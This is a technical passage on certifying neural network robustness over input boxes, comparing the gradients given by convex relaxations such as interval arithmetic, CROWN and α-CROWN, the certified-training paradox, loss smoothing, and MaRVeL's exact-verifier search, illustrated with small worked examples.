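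Smoothness does matter for the bounds that the weakest point touches. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to justify training on adversarial examples, and acknowledges that ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable. Their margins have creases where neurons switch on or off, and a weakest point can easily lie on one. Consider the margin $1-x_1+3|x_2-x_1|$ on a box where $x_1$ goes up to $q$ and $x_2$ goes further. The weakest point is at $x_1=x_2=q$, on a crease. The worst-case margin is $1-q$, so its derivative in $q$ is −1. But near that point, the margin's slope in $x_1$ is −4 where $x_1<x_2$ and +2 where $x_1>x_2$. A tiny rounding error in the solver's weakest point could produce either slope.

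The theorem also requires the point to be truly the weakest. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example from training, where the worst case is the input that maximizes the loss. A single ReLU neuron with weight $\theta$ has the loss $\max(\theta x',0)^2$, with $x'$ between −1 and 1. For $\theta=1$, the worst input is 1. The loss is flat at inputs below zero, so an inner search that stopped there would return a gradient of zero and training could not proceed.

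### Ties between weakest points

A region can have several weakest points. With the margin $1-|x|$ and the region from −0.5 to 0.5, both ends are equally weak. Moving the right end outwards lowers the worst-case margin by 1 per unit, but moving it inwards leaves the worst-case margin unchanged, because the left end is still at −0.5. So the worst-case margin has no ordinary derivative here, only a separate one for each direction. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends an envelope theorem by the economists Milgrom and Segal to many parameters by assuming that the derivatives exist. It notes that Danskin's theorem makes different assumptions and in general gives only directional derivatives.

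Ties have caused mistakes in the literature on training. In a maximum over convex functions, the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, but a network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* nevertheless derived a corollary that a step against a nonzero gradient at one worst-case input reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* constructs a counterexample in which such a step increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

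The problem is milder for boxes because the true gradient from a single weakest point can only pull bounds inwards, and a smaller box never has a lower worst-case margin. The size term still causes trouble because it pushes outwards every bound that this point does not touch. In the example, a gradient computed at the right end is zero for the left end, so the next step widens the region on the left to include inputs with a lower margin.

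MaRVeL, which gets its weakest points from a MILP solver, also departs from the formula. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen assign the derivative at a weakest point to both bounds of the feature, although the opposite bound should receive zero. When the weakest point is at the right end, this moves the right bound inward but also moves the left bound outward.

The relaxed gradient comes from applying the same calculus to the relaxed network, and it is the correct gradient of the certified bound. But the minimum that gives this bound may occur at a combination of feature changes and neuron offsets that no real input produces, and the lines that define the relaxation move whenever any bound changes.

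### Two inputs, worked through

Adding a second input to the made-up network lets a search trade one feature against another. This example comes from none of the papers, and it is small enough to solve by hand. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the original input is (0, 0), and the margin is

$$m=1-1.5x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-0.8x_2.$$

A symmetric box has half-widths $a$ for $x_1$ and $b$ for $x_2$. The margin is smallest at the corner $(a, b)$, where the neuron is active and the margin is $1-0.5a-0.8b$. The neuron's input ranges from $-a$ to $a$, so the parallel lines have slope 0.5 and the certified bound is $1-a-0.8b$. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of $1-1.5a-0.8b$.

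The penalty per unit of $b$ is 0.8 in all three formulas, because no unstable neuron lies between $x_2$ and the output. The true penalty per unit of $a$ is smaller, at 0.5, but under either relaxation it exceeds 0.8. The gap between the parallel lines is $0.5a$, which doubles the penalty per unit of $a$ to 1 and reverses the ranking.

Suppose the search maximises $a+b$. The best strategy is to first increase the half-width that uses less margin per unit, up to its limit of 1, and then use any remaining margin to increase the other. The figures below ignore the tiny positive margin that a strict certificate would need.

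| Search guided by | Box found $(a, b)$ | $a+b$ | After exact extension | $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | (1, 0.625) | 1.625 | no change | 1.625 |
| Parallel lines | (0.2, 1) | 1.2 | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 |
| Interval arithmetic | (0.13, 1) | 1.13 | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 |

With the parallel lines, the search uses 0.8 of the margin on $b$ and has 0.2 left for $a$. An exact verifier can then extend $a$ to 0.4, where the worst-case margin reaches zero. The resulting box (0.4, 1) is maximal among symmetric boxes, since $b$ is at its limit and $a$ cannot grow, but the largest box is (1, 0.625). Reaching it requires reducing $b$ by 0.375 to gain 0.6 in $a$, and the relaxed gradient points the other way.

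The augmented Lagrangian method would behave the same way. Its multiplier $\lambda$ converts margin into size, so the gradient for each half-width is 1 minus $\lambda$ times the rate at which widening it reduces the margin. With the relaxed rates, the search narrows $a$ and widens $b$ for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 1.25. With the true rates, it widens $a$ and narrows $b$ for any $\lambda$ between 1.25 and 2.

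Interval arithmetic is looser than the parallel lines, and its box is smaller before extension. After extension the two boxes are the same, because both relaxations rank the costs in the same wrong order. A relaxation that put the cost of $a$ at 0.85 would have a much smaller gap but still lead to $b=1$. A relaxation that put it at 0.75 would lead to $a=1$, and exact extension would then give the maximum. When the measure is a sum, a small change in the gradient can have no effect or a large one.

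The outcome is different when the search maximises the area, as Liu and colleagues' method would. Each half-width then uses half the margin, regardless of how much margin it uses per unit, so the relaxed search ends at (0.5, 0.625), where $b$ is correct and $a$ is half as large as it should be. If an exact verifier extends $a$ first, it reaches (1, 0.625), which is also the maximum for area. If it extends $b$ first, it reaches (0.5, 0.94), with only three-quarters of the best area. When the objective is volume and the bound is linear, an error in the margin one feature uses per unit therefore affects only that feature's half-width, while under a sum it can determine how the margin is split between features. Certified bounds of real networks are not linear in the half-widths, so even with a volume objective, an error in one feature can affect the half-widths of others.

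### Averaged slopes and moving lines

A real ReLU neuron has a slope of 0 or 1, except at the switching point. Its parallel lines have slope $u/(u-l)$, the fraction of the neuron's input range that is positive. At the weakest point of the two-input example, the neuron is active, so its true slope is 1. The lines have slope 0.5, an average over the whole box, so they cancel only 0.5 of the 1.5 that $x_1$ directly subtracts from the margin.

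The relaxation's average slopes multiply along each path through the network. If a feature reaches the output through three unstable neurons in a row, each relaxed to a line of slope 0.5, the path contributes an eighth of its full strength to the relaxed bound's slope. In the real network, the path contributes its full strength when all three neurons are active and nothing otherwise. Some of these errors cancel where many paths meet, but not necessarily equally for every feature.

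The lines also move as the box changes. To see how much of the error this causes, let $x_1$ range from $-p$ to $q$. Ignoring $x_2$, the certified bound is

$$1-1.5q+\frac{q^2}{p+q}.$$

At $p=q$ its derivatives can be divided into a part with the lines held fixed and a part from their movement:

| Derivative in | Lines held fixed | Movement of the lines | Relaxed gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
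| $p$ (left) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $q$ (right) | −1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

Extending the region to the left worsens the result only because it moves the lines. It adds inputs for which the neuron is off, which lowers the slope of the lines even at the right end, where the neuron is on. In a symmetric box the two movements cancel, leaving a derivative of −1 for $a$. They cancel only if the original input lies exactly at the neuron's switching point.

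Letting the two sides move separately, as Amoeba does, would not fix the search in this example. Of all the asymmetric boxes that the parallel lines can certify, the one with the largest total width has $x_1$ from −1 to about 0.15 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. Exact extension raises the upper bound on $x_1$ to 0.4, for a total width of 3.4. The maximum is 3.625, with $x_1$ covering its full range and $x_2$ going from −1 to 0.625. The search extends the left side, which uses none of the margin, but it still uses too much of the margin on $x_2$.

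Moving lines can even give a derivative the wrong sign. For example, the modified one-input margin $1-0.4x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a minimum of 1, at $x=0$, in any region that contains zero. Over the region from −0.5 to 0.5, the parallel lines give a certified bound of 0.95. Extending the left end to −0.6 raises the bound to 0.967, and at −0.75 it reaches the exact value of 1. The certified bound rises even though growing a region can never raise its true worst-case margin. The error is harmless here because extending the region to the left doesn't lower the true minimum. But in a search, shrinking a single bound of a failed box won't necessarily bring the box closer to a certificate.

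### Worst cases that no single input attains

Interval arithmetic evaluates each part of the margin at its own worst input. In the two-input example, it evaluates $-1.5x_1$ at $x_1=a$ but takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ as zero, which requires $x_1\le 0$. As a result, its lower bound on the margin falls three times as fast as the true worst-case margin when $a$ grows. The same kind of error can occur without an unstable neuron. If the original input were at $x_1=0.5$ and $a$ stayed below 0.5, the neuron would be active throughout the box, and the true worst-case margin would still fall by 0.5 per unit of $a$. The interval bound would fall by 2.5 per unit, because interval arithmetic would evaluate one occurrence of $x_1$ at the right end of its range and the other at the left.

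Liu and colleagues introduce a similar error at the output by bounding the correct class's score and the rival's separately. Suppose a feature adds the same amount to both scores. It has no effect on the margin between them, so its interval could cover the whole permitted range. But if the feature has a weight of 1 in each score, extending its interval by 1 in both directions reduces the margin's lower bound by 2, because the correct score's lower bound falls by 1 and the rival's upper bound rises by 1. Bounding the difference between the scores as a single output removes this error.

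Liu and colleagues bound each neuron independently of the others in its layer. In the first layer, a neuron reaches its lower limit $l$ at one corner of the box and its upper limit $u$ at the opposite corner. The slope and offset of its lines depend on both limits. If the neuron is unstable and has non-zero weights for every pixel, both bounds of every pixel affect its lines and therefore the certified bound. For an MNIST image, the relaxed gradient can thus have 1,568 non-zero entries, but at least half of them should be zero when the weakest point is unique.

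In later layers, the relaxed calculation also sets the offset of every unstable neuron to its worst value at the same time, although different inputs would usually produce those values. The gap between the relaxed bound and the true worst case usually grows with the box, so the relaxed gradient tends to overstate how much widening a feature's range worsens the output. The overstatement is probably largest for features that feed strongly into unstable neurons. This bias recurs at every step of the search, so it doesn't average out as random noise would.

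### Jumps

The parallel lines at least give a certified bound that changes continuously. As a neuron's lower limit approaches zero from below, its slope approaches 1 and its offset approaches 0, which are the values for a stable neuron whose lower limit is above zero. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove this continuity for changes in a network's weights, both for this relaxation and for interval arithmetic. Their argument also applies to changes in a box, because the neurons' limits depend continuously on the box's bounds. The gradient can still jump. In the one-input network, the magnitude of the relaxed gradient with respect to the left bound jumps from 0 to 1 as that bound crosses zero.

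Other relaxations make the certified bound itself jump. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses the same upper line as the parallel method, but its lower line is zero if $-l\ge u$ and the neuron's input $\hat z$ otherwise. This choice keeps the area between the lines small, but the lower line switches abruptly when the limits $l$ and $u$ are equally far from zero.

In the two-input example, suppose $x_2=0$ and $p=0.4$. With $q=0.39$, the lower line is zero and the certified bound is $1-1.5\times 0.39=0.415$. With $q=0.41$, the lower line is $x_1$ and the bound is $1-0.5\times 0.41=0.795$. This increase in $q$ enlarges the region and lowers its worst-case margin from 0.805 to 0.795, but almost doubles its certified bound. Just before the switch, the bound's derivative in $q$ is −1.5, which does not reflect the higher values beyond it.

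This can split the certifiable boxes into separate groups. Suppose $x_2$ may now rise to 0.625, which uses half the margin, while $p$ stays at 0.4. CROWN's lower lines certify the box if $q$ is at most 1/3, or if it is above 0.4 and at most 1, the limit. A search that starts with a small $q$ and keeps its certificate at every step stops at 1/3. To reach $q = 1$, which is three times as far, it would have to pass through boxes without a certificate. In a symmetric box around (0, 0), the two limits are equally far from zero, so the lower line stays at zero and CROWN gives the same bound as interval arithmetic. Liu and colleagues use a shared slope, which avoids these jumps in their search.

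Jovanović and colleagues describe a relaxation called hBox, whose bound jumps when a neuron becomes unstable. It represents a stable neuron exactly and replaces an unstable one with its interval limits. For the one-input network with the right end at 0.5, the hBox bound is 0.75 while the left end is at or above zero, and drops to 0.25 as soon as the left end goes below zero.

To see whether jumps occur in practice, Jovanović and colleagues trained a five-layer MNIST network in the ordinary way, shifted its first-layer weights along a gradient and plotted the lower bound of one output. The bounds from CROWN and hBox had visible jumps, more of them for CROWN, while those from interval arithmetic and parallel lines had none. The researchers argue that a jump can move gradient descent to an area from which it does not recover.

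They also found a problem they call sensitivity in the relaxations that use sloping lines. As the first-layer weights shift in a straight line, interval arithmetic gives an output bound that is piecewise linear in the size of the shift. With parallel lines, every layer's slopes are fractions built from the previous layer's limits, so the output bound is a ratio of two polynomials. For $B$ blocks of layers after the first hidden layer and $M$ neurons per layer, the degree can be as high as $2\cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$, which is 18 million for three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first-layer limits are also linear in the half-widths, so the same maximum degree applies to a box search. Real bounds are probably much simpler, but functions of this kind can have many local optima and saddle points where gradient methods stop. In one of their experiments, ascent with the parallel lines stopped at a low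 local maximum while ascent with interval arithmetic went higher, even though the parallel lines gave the tighter bound at every point plotted.

Later work on training, such as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), builds on this diagnosis and tries to smooth the loss. The evidence for box searches is less direct, because Jovanović and colleagues varied a network's weights, whereas a box search varies the bounds of a region. Both act through the limits of the first layer, so the same switches exist, but a box search may cross them more or less often.

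### Local optima under the true gradient

In the two-input example, the worst-case margin is linear in the half-widths, so a search with the true gradient would reach the maximum from any starting box. The relaxation therefore causes the entire loss. In real networks, decision boundaries are curved and broken, and even the true gradient can lead to the wrong maximal box.

This can happen in the L-shaped example, whose rectangle is 10 wide and 6 high. The margin $\max(5-x_1,\,2-x_2)$ produces the L, and a ReLU network can represent it exactly. For a box whose lower left corner is at (0, 0), with its right bound at $r$ and its top at $h$, the worst-case margin is

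$$M=\max(5-r,\ 2-h).$$

Suppose the search maximises the sum of the widths, starting from the point (1, 1). While there is margin to spare, it follows the gradient of the sum, which moves all the bounds outwards at the same speed. The top and right bounds therefore reach 2 together. Once the top bound passes 2, the right bound has to stop at 5, while the top bound continues to 6. The search ends with the tall box, although the flat box has the larger sum.

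At the tall box, the true gradient correctly shows that moving the right bound outward reduces the worst-case margin at a rate of 1, while small movements of the top do not change it. To reach the flat box, the search would have to lower the top from 6 to 2, which reduces the sum from 11 to 7, before it could move the right bound to 10. The gradient does not lead the search to lower the top, because doing so slightly would not improve the margin. A search that started with the right bound at 4.6 and the top at 1.2 would move the right bound past 5 first and end with the flat box.

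The starting point and the path therefore matter as well as the gradient, and a relaxed gradient can occasionally do better than the true one because it happens to lead towards the right corner. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's guarantee for MaRVeL reflects this limit. They prove that, under idealised conditions including a precise solver and small steps, MaRVeL returns a maximal box, which cannot grow on any side but may not be the largest possible. In their worked example, a small network with two inputs, MaRVeL returns such a box, but the optimal box has an average width 7% larger. Local optima may not account for all of that difference, because MaRVeL also freezes a bound once it has admitted a misclassified input, and a frozen bound cannot move outwards again even if another side later moves inwards.

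## Does a tighter relaxation give a better gradient?

In the two-input example, the search with the parallel lines widened the wrong feature because the lower line under the ReLU was too shallow. A steeper lower line would have corrected the search and tightened the bound. Some verifiers now adjust this line for each region. In experiments on training networks, however, tighter relaxations have often led gradient descent to worse results.

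### Tuning the lower lines

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the slope of this lower line at each unstable neuron as a free variable, keep the upper line fixed, and search for the slopes that give the highest certified bound. The method is called α-CROWN because α denotes the slopes. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping the search early may loosen the bound but cannot make it unsound.

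*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the algorithm. The algorithm first computes limits for every neuron by interval arithmetic and gives each unstable neuron a starting slope. It then passes the lines through the layers to obtain a certified bound, differentiates the bound with respect to the slopes, and moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. It resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. It repeats the bound computation and slope update $T$ times. With $T=0$ and every slope set to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, the algorithm reduces to CROWN, also called DeepPoly.

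With a lower slope of $s$, the certified bound in the two-input example is

$$1-(1.5-s)\,a-0.8\,b.$$

The bound's derivative in $s$ is $a$, which is positive, so tuning raises $s$ to 1. At $s = 1$, the bound equals the worst-case margin, its gradient is the true gradient, and the search reaches the maximum. Any slope above 0.7 is enough to rank the two half-widths correctly.

Full tuning also removes the jumps that CROWN's rule causes. In the earlier example, moving the right end from 0.39 to 0.41 raised CROWN's bound from 0.415 to 0.795. With full tuning, the bound falls smoothly from 0.805 to 0.795 over the same move. Part of the jump can remain if the tuning starts from CROWN's slopes and stops after a few steps.

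Xu and colleagues cite a result by Salman and others that, for the same neuron limits, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program built from triangles. Tuning the slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, because the limits of neurons in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Xu and colleagues tune the slopes for both the limits and the final bound, whereas the linear program takes the limits as given. Their complete verifier ran about 30 times faster than a basic branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs.

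The technique is still in use. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the tuned bounds as competitive with linear programming and efficient to run on graphics processors. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α-β-CROWN tunes the limits and the final bound together.

### A higher bound with the same gradient

α-CROWN has no free slope for the upper line, and the small network with margin $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ shows why this matters. Let the region extend from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ at least 0.5. The second neuron lowers the margin, so the certified bound depends on its upper line, which is $k(x+\varepsilon)$ with $k=(0.5+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$. The first neuron raises the margin, so the bound depends on its lower line, $sx$. The best choice is $s=k$, because the terms in $x$ then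 cancel:

$$1-k\varepsilon=0.75-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The parallel lines gave a bound of $0.5-\varepsilon/2$, so tuning raises the bound by 0.25 at every size and certifies regions up to $\varepsilon=1.5$ instead of 1. But the relaxed gradient is −0.5 in both cases, and the true gradient is zero.

In a real network, some neurons raise the margin and others lower it, so tuning will probably correct only part of the gradient's error. Better limits would also improve the upper lines, but only from the second hidden layer onwards, because the limits in the first hidden layer are already exact when the input region is a box.

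A tighter bound can still be worth having when its gradient is no better, because the final loop then stops shrinking the box earlier.

### The cost inside a search

Each round of tuning requires a full backward pass through the network. A box search changes the region at every step, so $T$ rounds of tuning per step make the search take roughly $T$ times as long. On the smallest MNIST network in Li and colleagues' tests, the symmetric search took about 1.4 seconds. With 20 rounds of tuning at each step, it would take roughly half a minute.

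A search could probably use fewer rounds of tuning by keeping the slopes from the previous box and tuning them once or twice per step. The old slopes remain sound, and they should be close to the best slopes for the new box because consecutive boxes differ little.

The search can also hold the slopes fixed when it computes the gradient with respect to the half-widths, rather than differentiating through the tuning. The envelope argument for weakest points applies here too. At the best slopes, small changes in the slopes have no first-order effect on the bound, except where a slope is held at 0 or 1 and cannot move further in the direction that would help. If the tuning stopped early, the result is still the correct gradient of a valid but looser bound.

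### The paradox of certified training

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can certify more inputs. For each training image, a relaxation bounds the class scores over a uniform ball around the image. The training algorithm computes a loss from the worst scores these bounds allow and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Region search uses the same kinds of bounds but differentiates them with respect to the region.

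Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations in this role. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the percentage of test images that each relaxation certified against the radius of the ball, and computed the area under the curve. This area is about 100 times the average certified radius. They then trained a convolutional network of the same design with each relaxation and counted the images that the same relaxation could certify at a radius of 0.3:

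| Relaxation | Tightness | Does the bound jump? | Sensitivity | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | No | 1 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | 1 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval limits | 2.15 | Yes | 2.0 million | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | No | 18 million | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | 18 million | 70.2% |

The third relaxation bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic and uses CROWN only for the final bound. Sensitivity is the maximum degree of the polynomials in an output bound, written as a function of a shift in the first-layer weights. Here it is given for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

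The loosest relaxation produced the most certifiable network, and the two tightest produced the least certifiable ones. Interval arithmetic also came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tested. In the sixth, CROWN with interval limits led by 41.1% to 40.4%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between interval runs with different random seeds.

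The comparison with hBox shows that the optimiser is the problem. hBox is provably tighter than interval arithmetic, so it certifies every input that interval arithmetic certifies on the same network. Weights found by training with interval arithmetic would therefore score at least as well under hBox. A perfect optimiser using hBox would then do at least as well as one using interval arithmetic. Yet on a fully connected MNIST network, training with hBox reached only 57.0%, against 74.0% with interval arithmetic. Likewise, if one relaxation certifies every box that another does, a perfect search using the first finds a certified box at least as large as a search using the second.

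### How much damage do jumps do?

To separate the effect of jumps from that of tightness, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval arithmetic in two ways. One version moved both limits of every neuron outwards by a constant $\omega$ before each ReLU. The other moved them by an amount that rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern between 0 and $\omega$, which made the bounds tighter than in the first version but introduced jumps. The table gives the average percentage of MNIST images certified after training:

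| Widening | Jumps per unit | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Sawtooth | 1 | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Sawtooth | 100 | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Sawtooth | 300 | 79.0% | 24.9% |
| Sawtooth | 1,000 | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bounds helped when jumps were rare, but training failed when jumps were dense. The lowest result, 11.3%, is what a network achieves with no useful training. Jumps can therefore severely harm training, but the experiment doesn't show how much of CROWN's poor result they explain.

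The parallel lines have no jumps, so jumps cannot explain their result. Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity. The evidence for this is weaker, because the sensitivity is only a worst-case degree and they had no comparable experiment that varied it alone. They also redesigned the existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but this often made another property worse, and none of the new versions beat interval arithmetic.

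The paradox depends on the ball's radius. At 0.1, the fully connected MNIST network reached 92.5% with parallel lines and 91.6% with CROWN, compared with 89.5% with interval arithmetic.

### Averaging over random changes

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues try to remove the obstacles without changing the relaxation. They replace the loss $L$ at the weights $\theta$ by its average over random changes $\xi$ to the weights:

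$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta+\xi)],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They prove that, unless the loss grows extremely fast, this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable even where $L$ jumps. Averaging also makes local minima shallower. Their toy network outputs $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when $w$ is at most zero and $w$ when it is positive, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ crosses zero. Its gradient is 0 to the left of the drop and 1 to the right, so it gives no sign of the drop. With $\sigma=0.1$, the averaged bound at $w=0$ is 0.54, and its slope of −3.5 shows that the bound falls as $w$ increases.

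The exact average requires too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. One is policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), which never differentiates the relaxation. It draws random changes $\xi_i$, evaluates the loss at $\theta+\xi_i$ and $\theta-\xi_i$, and adds up the changes, each multiplied by the difference between the two losses. PGPE detects the drop in the toy network because the two points in a pair can land on opposite sides of the drop.

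Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights. At the jump in the toy network, about half of these gradients are 0 and half are 1, so their average is about 0.5, which has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not recover the gradient of the averaged loss when the loss has jumps.

They trained a small convolutional network by each method and checked every result with the same exact verifier. This matters because a network trained with one relaxation can suit that relaxation alone. Jovanović and colleagues' best interval-trained network had 86.8% of images certified by interval arithmetic but only 12.4% by CROWN. With the exact verifier, the certified percentages were:

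| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.0 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 | – |

Smoothing lifted CROWN above interval arithmetic at the smaller radii, but not at the larger ones. Part of the gain from PGPE may come from starting with adversarially trained networks, which the ordinary runs did not do. RGS allows a fairer comparison because it used the same training settings as the ordinary gradient. On a larger, five-layer network, RGS raised CROWN's result from 95.95% to 97.15% on MNIST at radius 0.1, and from 53.16% to 54.91% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

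RGS did surprisingly well for a method that misses jumps. PGPE is limited in a different way, because with 256 evaluations per step it explores only 128 directions, while the MNIST network in the table has about 5,200 weights. On a network with only 1,100 weights, PGPE reached 85.0% and RGS 82.7%. Detecting jumps may therefore be an advantage when there are few variables. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether jumps, lack of smoothness and sensitivity explain the whole paradox.

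The noise also can't be too small or too large. In one plot of the CROWN loss, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\cdot10^{-4}$ flattened the loss almost completely. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS needs only two samples per step, so it takes twice as much computation as ordinary training but is up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

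Balauca and colleagues also trained the 1,100-weight network with α-CROWN. This certified 85.15% of the 10,000 images, compared with 85.00% with CROWN, a difference of 15 images. Each pass through the training data took more than three times as much processor time. But they tuned the slopes for only one step, from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. In the two-neuron network above, where the best slope at $\varepsilon=1$ is 0.75, such a step moves the slope from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the bound at zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about fully tuned slopes.

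In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) also train with bounds tighter than intervals. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a set and give each point in the set its own gradient. These gradients are partly directed towards the set's centre, so training shrinks the whole set instead of improving only its worst point. They report results competitive with other robust training methods. Together with the smoothing results, this suggests that tight bounds can be useful in training if the algorithm doesn't follow only the gradient of the worst case.

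### From weights to regions

None of these training experiments involves searching for a box, so their results apply to region search only by analogy. The analogy is closest for jumps, which also occur in a box search that uses CROWN's rule.

Interval arithmetic's success in training probably does not carry over to box search, because training can change the weights until interval bounds become tight, while a box search works with fixed weights. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, interval arithmetic certified an average radius of about 0.007, compared with 0.034 for CROWN. After adversarial training at a radius of 0.3, the averages were about 0.02 and 0.23. Even if interval arithmetic gave the search a smoother path to follow, it would stop certifying boxes at a much smaller size.

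Sensitivity may also matter less in a box search. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues' average half-widths for the network with 300 neurons per layer ranged from about 0.03 to 0.14. These are closer to 0.1, the radius at which the paradox mostly disappears, than to 0.3. This comparison is rough because the number of unstable neurons probably matters more than the radius, and that number also depends on how the network was trained.

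Smoothing could work for boxes too, by averaging the certified bound over small random changes to the box's lower and upper limits. An asymmetric MNIST box has 1,568 of these limits, not many more than the number of weights in the small network on which PGPE beat RGS. With 256 evaluations per step, a search that takes about 1.4 seconds could take several minutes. The average would not be a certificate, so the search would still have to check the final box with the original bound.

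However, smoothing would not correct a consistent bias. In the two-input example, the parallel lines give the bound $1-a-0.8b$. Because this bound is linear, averaging it over random changes to $a$ and $b$ leaves its gradient unchanged, and the search would still widen the wrong feature. Tuning the lower slope does correct the error in this example, so it is the more promising remedy when the search goes wrong because of bias rather than jumps.

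The nearest comparison of relaxations in a box search is between Amoeba and Liu and colleagues' method, but the two methods also use boxes of different shapes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the relaxation. A direct test would run the same search from the same starting boxes on the same networks, change only the relaxation that supplies the gradient, and measure every final box with one exact verifier. Neither Jovanović and colleagues nor Balauca and colleagues ran such a test.

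## How can an exact verifier steer the search?

MaRVeL, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the verification conference VMCAI in January 2023, differentiates the network itself, whereas a search that tunes or smooths a relaxation still follows the derivative of a bound. A MILP solver finds a weakest point of the current box, and a forward and a backward pass through the network then give the gradient of the margin at that point.

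The solver alone cannot guide the search because it computes the worst-case margin of one box, but not how that margin would change with the bounds. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen attribute this to the 0-or-1 switches in the encoding, which they say turn the encoding into a step function. The worst-case margin itself changes continuously as the bounds move, so it has a derivative for almost every box, but the solver doesn't compute that derivative.

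A precursor, *VeNuS* (2022), got search directions from a verifier in two ways. One treated the verifier as a black box, so it worked with any verifier. The other extended a particular verifier to compute the gradient of its own analysis. VeNuS found regions with average widths 1.28 times those of uniform balls and 2.49 times those of another non-uniform method, containing $10^{407}$ and $10^{314}$ times as many distinct images, respectively. MaRVeL needs weakest points from its verifier, but no gradient.

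### The objective and the step

MaRVeL gives each feature an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and looks for the box $I$ that maximises

$$\lVert I\rVert+\lambda\,M(I)\quad\text{such that}\quad l_i\le x_i\le u_i,$$

where $\lVert I\rVert$ is the size, $M(I)$ is the worst-case margin and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A box with a slightly negative margin can score well here if it is large enough. This cannot lead to a false certificate, because MaRVeL submits every box to the verifier and returns the last one that passed.

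The search starts from a box that contains only the original input. In each round, MaRVeL first runs DeepPoly (CROWN) and skips every rival class whose certified bound is positive. The MILP solver then finds the weakest points for each remaining rival. If DeepPoly rules out every rival, MaRVeL keeps the one with the lowest bound, because the optimiser still needs a direction.

Using several rivals keeps the box from backing away from one decision boundary straight into another. A weakest point with margin $m_k$ gets the weight

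$$w_k=\frac{e^{-m_k}}{\sum_j e^{-m_j}}.$$

Two points with margins of 0.1 and 0.5 get weights of 60% and 40%. The weights depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in the network were ten times larger, no classification would change, but the same two points would get 98% and 2%.

MaRVeL sets the balance from the lengths of the two gradients:

$$\lambda=\lambda_0\,\frac{\lVert\nabla\lVert I\rVert\rVert}{\lVert\nabla M\rVert}.$$

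The factor $\lambda_0$ starts at 0.99, so at first both terms have almost equal influence. Whenever a box fails verification or grows by less than a threshold, MaRVeL multiplies $\lambda_0$ by a constant below 1. This gives the margin less weight even after a failure, because by then MaRVeL has frozen the bounds that let the misclassified input in, and the remaining bounds have to keep growing. MaRVeL adds the two terms, divides the result by its length, and moves the bounds a small distance in that direction. It then resets any bound that has crossed the original input.

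Because MaRVeL gives both bounds of a feature the same derivative, even if the weakest point touches only one of them, its step has a simple form when size is the sum of the widths. Let $r_i$ be the weighted derivative of the margin with respect to feature $i$, and let $\bar r$ be the root mean square of these derivatives over all $d$ features. The size gradient has length $\sqrt{2d}$ and the margin gradient has length $\sqrt{2d}\,\bar r$, so before normalisation the bounds move by

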